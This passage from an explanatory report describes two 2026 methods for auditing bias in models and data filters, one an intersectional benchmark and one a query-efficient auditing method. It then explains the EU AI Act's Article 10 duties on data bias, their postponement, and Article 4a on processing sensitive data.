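Two methods from 2026 could make the final tests more informative or cheaper. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, built a benchmark of 479,066 test items for combinations of attributes. Each item is a slightly altered copy of an existing one, with "female employee" becoming "older female employee", for example, while the task and the right answer stay the same. For tasks with a right answer, they calculate

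aggravation = P(wrong after the change | right before)

masking = P(right after the change | wrong before)

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 items right. After the change, it gets 9 of those wrong and 8 of the other 10 right. Its score drops from 90 to 89, but 17 of its answers have changed. In tests of ten language models, Zhang and colleagues found changes in both directions even where overall scores barely moved, and the ranking of the models depended on which attributes the researchers combined.

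The benchmark wasn't designed to test data selection, but an auditor could run it on one model trained on selected text and another trained on random text, and compare how often each changes its answer. The same idea would work on a filter, by scoring pairs of documents that differ in one description of a person.

Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, reduced the number of times an auditor has to query a model. Their method trains two small language models to fit the answers received so far, one with the largest gap between groups that those answers allow and the other with the smallest. The auditor then queries the examples on which the two disagree most, which quickly narrows the range of possible gaps.

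The researchers tested the method on online comments, using a model into which they had deliberately built a large bias. The method needed 144 queries to estimate the gap in ranking accuracy to within 0.02, while ordinary sampling balanced by group needed 5,956. For a commercial model that predicted occupations from biographies, the method needed 340 queries and ordinary sampling needed 1,748. With a looser target of 0.05, they needed 148 and 212.

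This could help outsiders audit a filter that a company keeps private but lets them query. It would save little with a public encoder, which anyone can run on millions of examples. It also requires the auditor to have group labels and correct answers for the whole collection, and for web data the group labels are usually harder to get.

### What European law requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. Providers must also take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used.

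High-risk systems include those for certain uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education and credit scoring. They also include systems built into regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. A hiring tool built with a web dataset or an encoder such as CLIP can be high-risk, although the dataset or encoder alone is not.

The duty does not apply yet, because the EU postponed it in July 2026 through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the rules for systems in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for products under Annex I from 2 August 2028. The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the new schedule covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's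 third chapter, which include Article 10.

Article 10 does not require any of the comparisons described here. A provider could arguably comply by examining only the data that passed a filter, without counting what the filter removed or training a model on a random subset. The article does emphasize cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, which might cover repeated rounds of selection.

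The amended Act also addresses group labels. Article 4a, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. One condition is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities had asked for the "strictly necessary" limit in January 2026. Before recording the race of people in a training set, a provider would have to show that less intrusive data couldn't reveal the bias.
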